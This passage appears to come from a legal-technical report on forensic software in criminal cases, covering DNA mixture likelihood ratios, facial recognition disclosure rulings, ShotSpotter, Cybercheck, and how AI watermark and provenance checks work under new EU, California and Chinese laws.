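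Testers can still check whether the ratio is above 1 for known contributors and below 1 for known non-contributors. The share of contributors who score below 1 serves as a false negative rate, and the share of non-contributors who score above 1 serves as a false positive rate. Neither rate reflects the size of the ratio, so giving a non-contributor a ratio of 2 counts as the same error as giving them 2 billion.

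Testers use calibration to check whether a program's likelihood ratios are the right size. In a well-calibrated program, ratios of about 1,000 occur 1,000 times as often among contributors as among non-contributors. Even if every contributor scored 1,000 or more, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should. For ratios of 10,000 or more, the limit is one in 10,000.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 comparisons with known contributors and 100,000 with known non-contributors, and gets these invented results:

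| Reported ratio | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 1 | 40 | 99,000 |
| 1 to 100 | 60 | 900 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 200 | 95 |
| 10,000 or more | 700 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The program wrongly points away from 4 percent of contributors and towards 1 percent of non-contributors. It also passes the calibration check, which allows at most 1,000 non-contributors to score 100 or more and at most ten to score 10,000 or more. The actual counts were 100 and five.

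If a coding fault multiplied every ratio above 1 by 1,000, no result would cross 1, so the two error rates would stay at 4 percent and 1 percent. But all 1,000 misleading results for non-contributors would now have ratios of at least 1,000, when a well-calibrated program should produce no more than 100 that high. A laboratory that disclosed only the two error rates would hide a fault that overstated the evidence a thousandfold.

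Very large ratios are hard to check this way. Butler and colleagues quote a 2024 article by STRmix's developers, who explain that testing a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion non-contributor comparisons. Statisticians can reduce that number by oversampling the rare profiles that would score highly and then correcting for the oversampling.

The choice of non-contributors also matters, because a test on randomly chosen strangers does not show how the program treats a suspect whose brother left the DNA. Signature Science (2025), a private laboratory, reported in a conference poster on its validation of STRmix that the presence of relatives in a mixture sometimes inflated the likelihood ratios. It also tested degraded DNA and a wide range of mixtures to help decide which samples or contributors were unsuitable for comparison. The laboratory has an interest in being able to use STRmix,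 but it did not develop the program, and its finding about relatives is unfavorable to STRmix.

### How far the testing reaches

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found that published evidence supported some of these programs for mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* quotes this finding. PCAST wanted more testing before courts relied on the programs outside that range.

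The DC statement sets out the objection that the panel's report was scientifically unsound. TrueAllele's owner, Cybergenetics, called the limits "arbitrary" and its own program scientifically validated. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* cites a 2015 study of mixtures with up to five unknown contributors, some of whom supplied only 1 percent of the DNA. STRmix's supporters could later cite pooled validation data from 31 laboratories, which included mixtures where some contributors supplied little of the DNA. PCAST maintained its position in its January 2017 addendum, repeating that studies had tested complex mixtures "within a limited range of sample types".

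The panel's limits were crude, because a 10 percent share of a large sample may contain more DNA than a 30 percent share of a tiny one, and the amount of DNA affects how often alleles drop out. The objectors had a weaker response to the demand for tests on samples like the one in dispute.

NIST's review, published as a draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024, replaces fixed limits with a demand for validation data from known samples similar in complexity to the one being assessed. Butler and colleagues call this kind of software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but they decline to give it a general reliability rating. Both versions found that the public data lacked the detail outsiders would need to assess a result.

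Several laboratories invited the NIST team to examine their validation studies in private. The team declined because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. Laboratories must also pass audits, in which an auditor checks whether the laboratory has carried out a mixture study, but the audit provides no way to judge how well the program performed in that study.

Proficiency tests, which check analysts on prepared samples, have mostly used easy mixtures of two people with plenty of DNA. A more recent test used a mixture of four people in which some alleles had dropped out. Participants reported likelihood ratios ranging from 100 to a 1 followed by 28 zeros, and seven participants wrongly excluded a true contributor. The spread shows how much the answer can depend on choices that a single reported ratio leaves out, but it does not measure the error of any one program,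 because participants used different programs and compared different hypotheses.

### Gissantaner and the 7 percent contributor

*United States v. Gissantaner* depended on whether a laboratory had tested STRmix on a DNA contribution as small as the one attributed to the defendant. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner could not lawfully possess it because he had a felony conviction. An analyst concluded that three people's DNA was on the gun, and STRmix put their shares at 68, 25 and 7 percent. The 7 percent contributor had left about 49 picograms, the DNA of eight or nine cells. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favor of Gissantaner being that person.

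The trial judge, Janet Neff, heard experts from both sides and appointed two more. Both of her experts considered STRmix reliable in general but disagreed about this sample. She excluded the result. According to Duke Law (2020), an account by a scholar who signed a brief in the appeal, she focused on the state police laboratory's failure to validate the program for a mixture this complex. The laboratory's summary mentioned no mixture in which a contributor's share of the DNA was this small. Its supplementary data included such mixtures but omitted the likelihood ratios and false positive rates from those tests. Neff also wanted more testing by people independent of the developers.

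The Sixth Circuit reversed Neff's decision in March 2021. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) reasoned that a method must be testable under *Daubert* and that disputes over the quality of the testing usually go to the jury. In his view, peer review also did not require independent authors. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix, though he said only that at least two were by people who had not helped develop it. He criticised Neff for treating one of her experts, Dan Krane, as independent. Krane was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert and had already worked on the case for the defence.

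Sutton found that the laboratory had validated STRmix at these levels. It had tested one mixture with a 4 percent contributor and another with a contributor who left 26 picograms. These two examples are not conclusive, because a small share of a mixture can be a large amount of DNA, and a small amount can be a large share. A laboratory-made mixture in the supplementary data was a closer comparison, with a contributor who supplied 3.2 percent and 32 picograms. The data also included a sample from a past criminal case, at 4 percent and 10 picograms, but nobody can be certain who contributed to a casework sample.

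So the laboratory's validation included at least one sample with a contributor as small as Gissantaner. The opinion does not report what ratio STRmix gave for that sample, how many people's DNA it contained, or how often non-contributors scored above 1. Sutton left those gaps for cross-examination. He fairly pointed out that prosecutors had offered more data and Neff had declined it. She should have taken it before excluding the evidence. But if the laboratory had never calculated the missing rates, the jury would have heard "49 million" with no measure of how the program performs on so little DNA.

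Sutton took his error rate from the study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of non-contributors. He noted that most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios, which supports a result as high as 49 million. But the 99.1 percent figure is an average over other mixtures, and Butler and colleagues warn against applying overall reliability figures to a particular case. Neff's question about similar samples is closer to NIST's position than Sutton's answer is. It may also matter more now that the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 discourages judges from leaving such doubts to the jury.

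Sutton also found it puzzling that Neff would trust STRmix's estimate of the 7 percent share but doubt its likelihood ratio for the person who left it. These are different tasks, and a program may estimate quite well how much DNA a third person left while that person's genotype remains uncertain.

He was more persuasive in pointing out that the ratio concerns whose DNA was on the gun, not how it got there. Eight or nine cells could have come from something that Gissantaner and his roommate both touched, and the defence was free to argue that at trial.

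### Hillary and the disagreement between programs

In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York murder case, prosecutors had two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analyse DNA from under the fingernails of a twelve-year-old victim. Only STRmix linked Oral Hillary to the sample. The trial judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program internally, and later acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury. The Michigan laboratory in *Gissantaner* had done its own validation before using STRmix in casework, which helps reconcile the two rulings.

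Two programs can disagree partly because they differ in how faint a peak they count. If the faint peaks belong to someone else, counting them makes the suspect a less likely contributor, while leaving them out makes it easier to attribute the suspect's missing alleles to drop-out.

TrueAllele considers peaks down to a height of 10 units and also treats missing alleles and stutter differently from STRmix. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study that ran both programs on 48 mixtures and made 152 comparisons. The programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52 percent of the comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26 percent. Most of the differences would not have altered the conclusion, but about 9 percent could have. In one four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, STRmix gave a ratio of about a million to one in favour of inclusion,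 while TrueAllele gave more than ten million to one against.

A defence-side brief in the AI Incident Database accepts that disagreement between programs is not a flaw by itself, since each company designs its own model, but argues that the defence must be able to see the design choices behind the result. That is reasonable. Likelihood ratios of a billion and a trillion may both be defensible, and the difference would rarely matter to a jury. But when one program includes a person and the other excludes him, at least one result is misleading, and neither ratio shows which.

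## Facial recognition, gunshot detection and Cybercheck: vendor claims in criminal cases

Prosecutors usually present DNA software results through an expert, whom the defence can question. Police can also use detection software just to find a suspect, then build the case on other evidence. Prosecutors do not have to show that such an investigative lead is reliable, because they never offer it to the jury as proof, and the defendant may not know it exists. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports a Washington Post finding that police departments across the United States had obscured their use of facial recognition, which kept defendants from contesting the results.

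Facial recognition mostly supplies leads, but prosecutors have used two other products, ShotSpotter and Cybercheck, both as leads and as proof at trial. ShotSpotter detects gunfire, and Cybercheck's maker says it can place suspects at a crime scene from their online traces.

### From a camera image to a suspect

A face search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The operator chooses the frame and may brighten it, sharpen it or alter the facial expression. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, gives each photograph a similarity score, and ranks the highest-scoring ones. A person then reviews these candidates and decides which, if any, to pass to detectives.

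A facial recognition score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) reports that Michael King, a biometrics expert, explained to the New Jersey Supreme Court that scores depend on each system's algorithm and that police may set a low threshold so that the search always returns a full list of candidates. Such a search returns ten candidates even if the person in the probe image is not in the database, in which case all ten are wrong.

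Error rates for face software often come from one-to-one matching, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Testers call the false positive rate in these comparisons the false match rate. If it is 1 in 100,000, a stranger who picks up the phone has a tiny chance of unlocking it.

Now suppose police use the same software, at the same threshold, to search 2 million photographs for a robber who is not among them. The expected number of false matches is 2,000,000 divided by 100,000, or 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^2,000,000, which is almost exactly 1. Reducing that chance to about 2 percent would require a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. At a threshold that strict, the software would also miss more of the people it should find.

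Errors in real searches are not independent, because relatives resemble each other and some systems perform worse on some ethnic groups. A blurred probe image makes errors more likely. A useful error rate for a police search therefore has to come from tests of whole searches, with a database of similar size, images of similar quality, and some searches for people who are not in the database. The tests should also include the operator, who can reject a false candidate or accept one.

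### Arteaga and the thirteen items

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and took $8,950. A state police intelligence centre ran a face search, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective picked a still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then chose Arteaga from separate sets of six photographs. One had not been present at the robbery but thought she had seen the robber on an earlier visit.

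Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph with its score and the ranked lists of candidates. The trial judge refused to order prosecutors to produce the other eleven. She reasoned that the New York police held those items, that the software had merely supplied a photograph, and that the State would rely at trial on the two employees rather than an expert.

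In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the trial judge's decision and ordered the State to provide all eleven requested items. The court treated the New York unit as part of the prosecution team because it had run the facial recognition search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied two of the items. It also extended the reasoning of *Pickett* to software that prosecutors did not plan to mention at trial. The court observed that if the search had produced the wrong man, the employees would have had "no actual perpetrator to choose" from the photographs.

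The software selects people because they look like the person in the probe image, so a witness who picks out the same man may be misled by the same resemblance. Two employees recognised Arteaga, but their identifications would have been stronger confirmation if police had found him through a fingerprint. The court let the identifications stand, reasoning that why police suspect someone is irrelevant to whether a set of photographs is unfairly suggestive. That may be true of most reasons for suspicion, but it is less convincing when police suspect a man because he looks like the person in the probe image.

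Arteaga never got the material. *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (New Jersey Monitor, 2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide details of the technology, largely because the match had been made in another state. On appeal they had argued only that he should subpoena the information himself. Arteaga said he had been visiting relatives in New York State on the day of the robbery. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information.

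The appeal court did not specify a penalty if the State failed to comply. A defendant in custody could therefore win the order and still have to choose between pleading guilty and waiting for another round of litigation.

### What Miles changed

In January 2025 the New Jersey Appellate Division treated *Arteaga* as binding in any case where the State had used facial recognition. The defendant, Tybear Miles, had simply copied Arteaga's list of thirteen items. The State appealed, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that March to hear the case, according to New Jersey Courts' *State v. Tybear Miles* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026.

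After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021, an informer who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded two blocks away. He recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile photograph through a face search and reported a "positive match" for Miles. The informer then identified Miles's police photograph. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in stills recorded about ninety minutes before the shooting.

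No witness identified Miles as the gunman, and a bystander had handed police a note that gave the gunman's surname as Collins. The search results also gave inconsistent support for the "positive match". Miles ranked eighth out of ten candidates in one search, while his photographs filled the first five places in another. The state police had no record of either search.

Fasciale, who had written *Pickett* when he sat on the lower court, held for a unanimous court that *Arteaga* did not set a checklist of required disclosures. The State must identify the tools it used and explain how it used them, and in most cases a fair trial will require at least that much. Once the State shows good cause to withhold proprietary material such as source code, the *Pickett* test of particular need applies. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had not supported his request with an expert's declaration, and his lawyer told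 the court he did not know how helpful the code would be.

| Item requested | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software's name, maker and version | Ordered | Ordered |
| Source code | Ordered | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |
| Facial measurements used and their weights | Ordered | Same test, if proprietary |
| Error rates | Ordered, with how they were calculated | Key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
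| Results in federal vendor tests | Ordered | Ordered |
| Probe image and edited copies | Ordered | Ordered |
| Candidate list, matched photograph and scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Meaning of the scores | Ordered | Ordered |
| Database details | Ordered | Basic information ordered |
| Operator's report and qualifications | Ordered | Ordered |

This division seems sensible for Miles. The search started from a photograph of someone the informer already knew, and close relatives are much less likely than a shopkeeper to confuse him with a lookalike. The candidate lists and edited images will probably reveal more about his case than the code would.

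The ruling is less helpful on error rates. Publicly available error rates may describe one-to-one matching, or searches of a database very different from the one police used. A defendant will also need to know the size of the database to interpret them. If the State fails to produce the required material, the trial judge must choose a remedy, so Miles could still face the same problem as Arteaga. The ACLU of New Jersey, which had supported Miles, welcomed the decision as "one of the first state high court rulings of its kind".

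### The police argument for keeping leads out of discovery

Prosecutors argued that the face search was irrelevant to the case against Miles. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's brief in support of motion* contends that the informer's tip would have led police to Miles's sister and former girlfriend anyway, and that nobody had shown either witness a photograph produced by the software.

The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) argued more broadly in its own brief that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to account for every step of an investigation. It compared facial recognition to an informer, whose identity the law already lets prosecutors conceal unless the defence shows a strong need for it. The association warned that defendants would demand source code hoping to get charges dismissed, that small police forces could not produce software they did not own,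 and that vendors might stop selling to police.

The concern about cost is reasonable, and the *Miles* court largely addressed it by making source code harder to get. The comparison with an informer is weaker. Courts protect informers partly because people who are exposed may suffer retaliation and may refuse to help police again. Software faces no such danger, and a protective order can address a vendor's fear of competitors. The chiefs themselves accepted that defendants should learn how police used the search and whether it produced other candidates.

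The chiefs would also have allowed access to the code when a search produces "a random or uncorroborated lead to a particular suspect". That describes Arteaga's case quite well, although they thought the court had decided it wrongly. They regarded the two employees as independent corroboration, which overlooks the software's role in choosing the photograph.

The New Jersey Public Defender's *Amicus curiae brief of the Public Defender* (2025) countered that information about the search could discredit the investigation and point to another culprit. That argument applies whether or not the prosecution mentions the software at trial. Admissibility rules cover only evidence that a party offers, so even draft Rule 707, the proposed federal rule on machine output, would not apply to an undisclosed lead.

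### ShotSpotter: changed classifications and the 97 percent figure

ShotSpotter, from a company now called SoundThinking, detects gunfire with microphones on rooftops and lampposts. When at least three microphones pick up a shot, software can calculate its location from the differences in arrival time. Sound travels about 34 metres in a tenth of a second, so small timing errors can throw off the location, as can buildings that block or reflect the sound. The software also classifies the noise as gunfire, fireworks or something else. An employee listens to the recording and can override the classification before police get an alert, usually within a minute. For court cases, staff later prepare a more detailed report and may revise the location or the number of shots.

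Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with the May 2020 murder of Safarain Herring, a passenger in his car. Williams said that someone in another car had fired. A defence filing, which Vice reported on in 2021, said that the gunshot detection software had first classified the sound as a firework and an employee had changed it to a gunshot. It also alleged that the company later moved the sound's reported location about a mile, to a place near where a camera had recorded Williams's car.

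The company denied moving the shot. It said the coordinates had barely changed and the street address in the first alert was only a label for a large park. An expert could check this by comparing the coordinates in the two reports, without seeing any code. Even a very accurate location would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether the shot came from inside the car or beside it. When the defence challenged the method, prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 they asked the judge to dismiss the case. Williams had been in jail for nearly a year, the Associated Press reported.

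In 2016, a police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons and said that Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter initially classified the noise as a helicopter. Employees reclassified it as gunfire and eventually counted five shots, one more than the officer had fired. Paul Greene, who testified for the company, said that police had asked it to look for shots the system had missed. An analyst who knows which answer the customer wants is more likely to find it in an unclear recording. The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun, and the judge later set that conviction aside.

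Appeal courts have differed over how closely judges must examine gunshot detection evidence. The Nebraska Supreme Court upheld its use in *State v. Hill* (2014). In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeal court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the technology before admitting the evidence.

The company has advertised an accuracy of 97 percent, based largely on the errors that its police customers report. Suppose it sends 1,000 alerts. Officers find evidence of a shooting after 90 of them, report 30 as mistakes, and find nothing either way after the other 880. Counting only the reported mistakes as errors gives an accuracy of 97 percent, although nobody knows what caused most of the sounds. A consultancy hired by the company supported the figure, but it also relied on customers' reports.

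Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9 percent of some 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts. The other 91 percent may include real gunfire, because people who fire guns often leave before police arrive. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, which would have to come from tests on fireworks, backfiring engines and other noises known not to be gunfire. Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter analyst, testified in a San Francisco case in 2017 that the company's sales and marketing department, not its engineers, had set the accuracy figure it guaranteed at the time.

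### Cybercheck: accuracy without records

Cybercheck's results were even harder to check, because the system kept no record of how it reached them. Its Canadian maker, Global Intelligence, sold it to American police for as little as $309 a case. The company says the software searches public information online, builds a "cyber profile" of a person's email addresses and other identifiers, and finds wireless networks that the person's devices have contacted. Crime and Justice News reports that the founder, Adam Mosher, said it was more than 90 percent accurate.

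WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) examined more than a dozen cases. In Akron, Ohio, police were investigating Phillip Mendoza over the shooting of a toddler on 2 August 2020. Phone and Google records had not placed him at the scene. An employee apparently asked Cybercheck about 20 August by mistake, and it reported that he was at the scene on that date, with "93.13 percent" accuracy. A second report gave the correct date but was otherwise identical, including the time of day, the networks and the accuracy figure. The company stood by both reports and said it was not unusual to find the same profile and device at a location on different dates.

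Mosher also testified that only one of 2,900 searches for people's locations since January 2021 had turned out to be wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the individual scores. If 93 percent were a typical score and meant, as it appears to, that a result had a 93 percent chance of being right, about 200 of those searches should have been wrong.

Police customers gave WIRED other examples. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an address in one report had never existed. In a Colorado murder case, the report named a router at a house, but the person who had lived there for more than twenty years had never owned a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst called the information on a missing child "completely false".

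Mosher said the system searched too much data to keep it all, and that a skilled investigator could reproduce its results from public sources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, where Mosher had taken courses, disagreed. Identifying a device that has contacted a wireless network requires either intercepting the signal or getting logs from the device or network, and neither is public. Even with the complete source code, an expert might not have been able to recreate a particular result, because the data behind it was gone.

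Defence lawyers asked for the code anyway and, according to an NBC News article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and the tool's past use. Mosher had testified that the tool had a million lines of code and more than 700 algorithms. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, told WIRED that experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines, which searched public websites.

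In the prosecution of Javion Rankin, the State said it could not obtain Cybercheck's algorithms, and the trial judge excluded the Cybercheck report. FindLaw's *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* shows that the appeal court reversed that order in September 2024 because the judge had tried to replicate the results himself on Google, and judges may not investigate facts outside the record.

A week earlier, the same court had reversed another exclusion in *State v. Carr* (Sutton, 2024), in which two brothers were charged with murder. Mosher had testified that he would not "blindly send" the material to the defence "even under a protective order", although he had offered in another case to show experts the system in person. The trial judge gave the State 48 hours to produce the material, then excluded the evidence. Presiding Judge Sutton (not the federal judge who decided *Gissantaner*) thought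 exclusion too severe, because the defence had waited until two weeks before trial to seek an order and nobody had served Mosher with a subpoena.

A short delay to test Mosher's offer would have been fairer, and the court could then have excluded the evidence if he refused adequate access. Sutton left open whether a product sold only to law enforcement is "reasonably available" to prosecutors even when its maker holds the code. If it is, prosecutors could not avoid their duty to disclose by leaving everything with the vendor. Neither appeal decided whether Cybercheck worked.

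When Cybercheck itself came under scrutiny, prosecutors usually withdrew it. In a Texas murder case, a Cybercheck report with a claimed accuracy of 97.25 percent stated that the suspect's profile had contacted a printer near the crime scene. Prosecutors withdrew the report halfway through a *Daubert* hearing, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher, because nobody could find the printer. The jury convicted the man on other evidence. Akron's prosecutors dropped Cybercheck from Mendoza's case two days before a similar hearing, and later from three more cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable.

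By contrast, Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, two Ohio defendants whose lawyers did not challenge Cybercheck, were convicted of murder, and an appeals court upheld both convictions. The county prosecutor's office told WIRED that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had independently found some of the facts that Cybercheck had reported. That may support the verdicts, but it does not validate Cybercheck's reports, because prosecutors are more likely to take a case to trial when other evidence matches the software's findings.

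Cybercheck sometimes produced correct leads. It placed an abducted Illinois girl and her mother in Oregon, where police later learned they had been living. But its report contained no supporting evidence, so the sergeant on the case could not use it to get a search warrant. In New York, state police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint over a twenty-year-old murder. Messages published in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) show that a police investigator and Mosher knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence.

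By October 2024 Ohio's state investigators had decided not to renew their trial contract, and the sheriff's office in Akron's county was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. The county's prosecutors were asking other companies whether they could provide the same service.

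## Watermark and provenance checks that new laws require

AI companies can make their output easier to recognise by adding a signal when they generate it. A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that software can look for. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes the file's origin and edits. Laws in Europe, California and China now require such signals, so litigants will probably offer the results of checks for them as evidence.

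### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The amending regulation that set this grace period also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business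 federation.

The Act does not name a technique. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out a voluntary way to comply, and acknowledge that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies that sign the code generally put both a signed metadata record and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio, video and documents that can hold metadata (descriptive data attached to a file). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only in text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). According to the code, the watermark may be less reliable in text just over that length than in very long text. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. A company that does not sign must show regulators that its own methods are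 adequate.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on the same day as Article 50. As first enacted in SB 942, it applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and required their makers to offer a free "AI detection tool". SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed the user threshold and renamed the tool a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool only has to recognise output from its own company's system.

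SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), covers images, video and audio but not text. Each company must embed a hidden disclosure that gives its name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must also state whether the system created or altered the content, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) adds that a company may now send users to a qualifying third-party tool instead of building its own. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and must not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, new cameras and phones must embed provenance data by default.

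China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require visible labels as well as a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers that the item is AI-generated if they find it, possibly AI-generated if they have only the uploader's word, or suspected of being AI-generated if they find only other traces. A court would learn more from this grading than from a bare "yes", because it shows what evidence the platform had.

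### From compliance tool to exhibit

These laws specify what companies must build or display, and leave the admissibility and weight of detection results to the ordinary rules of evidence. Under the European code, even a company's adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act.

Results can still reach a courtroom easily, since anyone can upload an image to a free tool and print the answer. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the European code also lets users export a result with a digital signature, a timestamp, an identifier and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. In an American court, such an export would help authenticate the report under Rule 902(13) by showing which file the tool checked and when, but it would not show that the tool was right. The Commission's approval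 of the code concerns how companies can demonstrate compliance and does not measure any detector's error rates, though a judge might assume that a tool required by law has passed an official accuracy test.

California's tools might not help the magazine in the opening example, because they don't have to check text. An AI company that follows the European code would have a text detector, but the code allows it to restrict access to verified experts because text detection is less reliable. The writer might then have to hire an expert to run the check on her article.

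### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks from among the likelier ones. The watermarking method called KGW, after three of its inventors, changes that choice slightly:

1. The program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list.
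2. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model chooses as usual, so it leans towards green tokens but can still use a red one that fits much better.
4. The program makes a new split for the next position.

A reader who lacks the key sees ordinary prose. Someone with the key can recreate the lists, count the green tokens and compare the total with what chance would produce. If T is the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the number of green tokens in the text, the score is:

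z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average. If the detector counts 130, then z is 30 divided by √50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

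Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. With a threshold of 4, a text of 200 tokens needs 129 green ones, or about 65 percent. A text of 50 tokens needs 40, or 80 percent, and a model with only a slight bias towards green tokens will seldom reach that share.

The figure of 1 in 90,000 assumes that each token in unmarked text has an independent 50 percent chance of being green. Repetition breaks this assumption. If an article repeats a company's name thirty times and that name's tokens happen to be green, the detector counts one chance result thirty times unless it ignores repeats. The figure also applies to a single test, and the chance of a false flag grows with the number of tests, as it does in a face search. A magazine that ran 1,000 human-written articles through the detectors of 20 AI companies would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one false flag. The probability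 that a person wrote a flagged article is a different figure, which also depends on the base rate and on how else a watermark could have got there.

Unigram, a variation on this design, uses one fixed green list for the whole text, so changing a word affects only that word. In KGW, changing a word also changes the split for the next one. Suppose an editor replaces every fourth token in the 200-token example. Under KGW, about 100 tokens return to the chance rate, the expected green count falls to 115, and z drops to 2.1. Under Unigram, only 50 tokens return to the chance rate and z drops to about 3.2, which is still below the threshold. But because Unigram's list is fixed, a person writing about a subject whose vocabulary happens to be green could score high in everything they write.

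Google's SynthID-Text runs a keyed tournament among candidate tokens and adds the winner to the text. Its detector can return "uncertain" as well as "yes" or "no."

### What a valid signature establishes

Provenance records depend on cryptography rather than statistics. The AI system or camera computes a hash of the file, adds statements about the file's origin, and signs the package with a private key. To check the record, software recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file or the statements since they were signed.

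A valid signature establishes that someone who held the private key signed the provenance statements, and that the signed material has not changed since. A certificate links the key to a named company or device. California's law defines a digital signature as a method of identifying who "attests to the information" in the signed section. This definition is useful for courts because a digital signature, like a signature on an affidavit, identifies who made a statement but does not show that the statement is true.

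A validly signed record can mislead in several ways. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Its clock may be wrong, or a thief may have copied its signing key. The European code acknowledges that a program running on a user's computer may be unable to keep its key secure, so a signature from such a program deserves less trust than one made on a company's servers.

The record is also easy to lose. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the group behind a widely used standard for these records, explains that the standard exposes tampering but cannot stop someone from removing the record. A watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from its contents, can sometimes lead back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

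The record also will not usually identify the person who made a fake. California's verification tools must withhold personal information unless the person it concerns has expressly agreed to include it. A prosecutor who wants to prove that a particular defendant generated an image will need account records from the AI company. If the company has kept those records, the unique identifier in the disclosure may help to find them.

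### Tamim and Khan's test

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested text watermarks against the *Daubert* factors. They generated 30 watermarked texts from 15 prompts with each of KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They then used a small language model to make fifteen attempts at paraphrasing each text, and kept the 846 paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning and changed enough of the wording. They also ran the detectors on paraphrases of unwatermarked human writing.

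| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text (open-source version) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered marked texts detected | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| False negative rate | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human controls flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

The high false negative rates were measured on texts only 50 tokens long. For either KGW or Unigram to detect a watermark, the text's z-score had to reach 4, which at that length requires about 40 of the 50 tokens to be green if half the vocabulary is green. The European code's explicit duty to watermark plain text applies only above 200 tokens. The test is good evidence against relying on a watermark in a short message or a product review, but much weaker evidence against relying on one in a magazine article.

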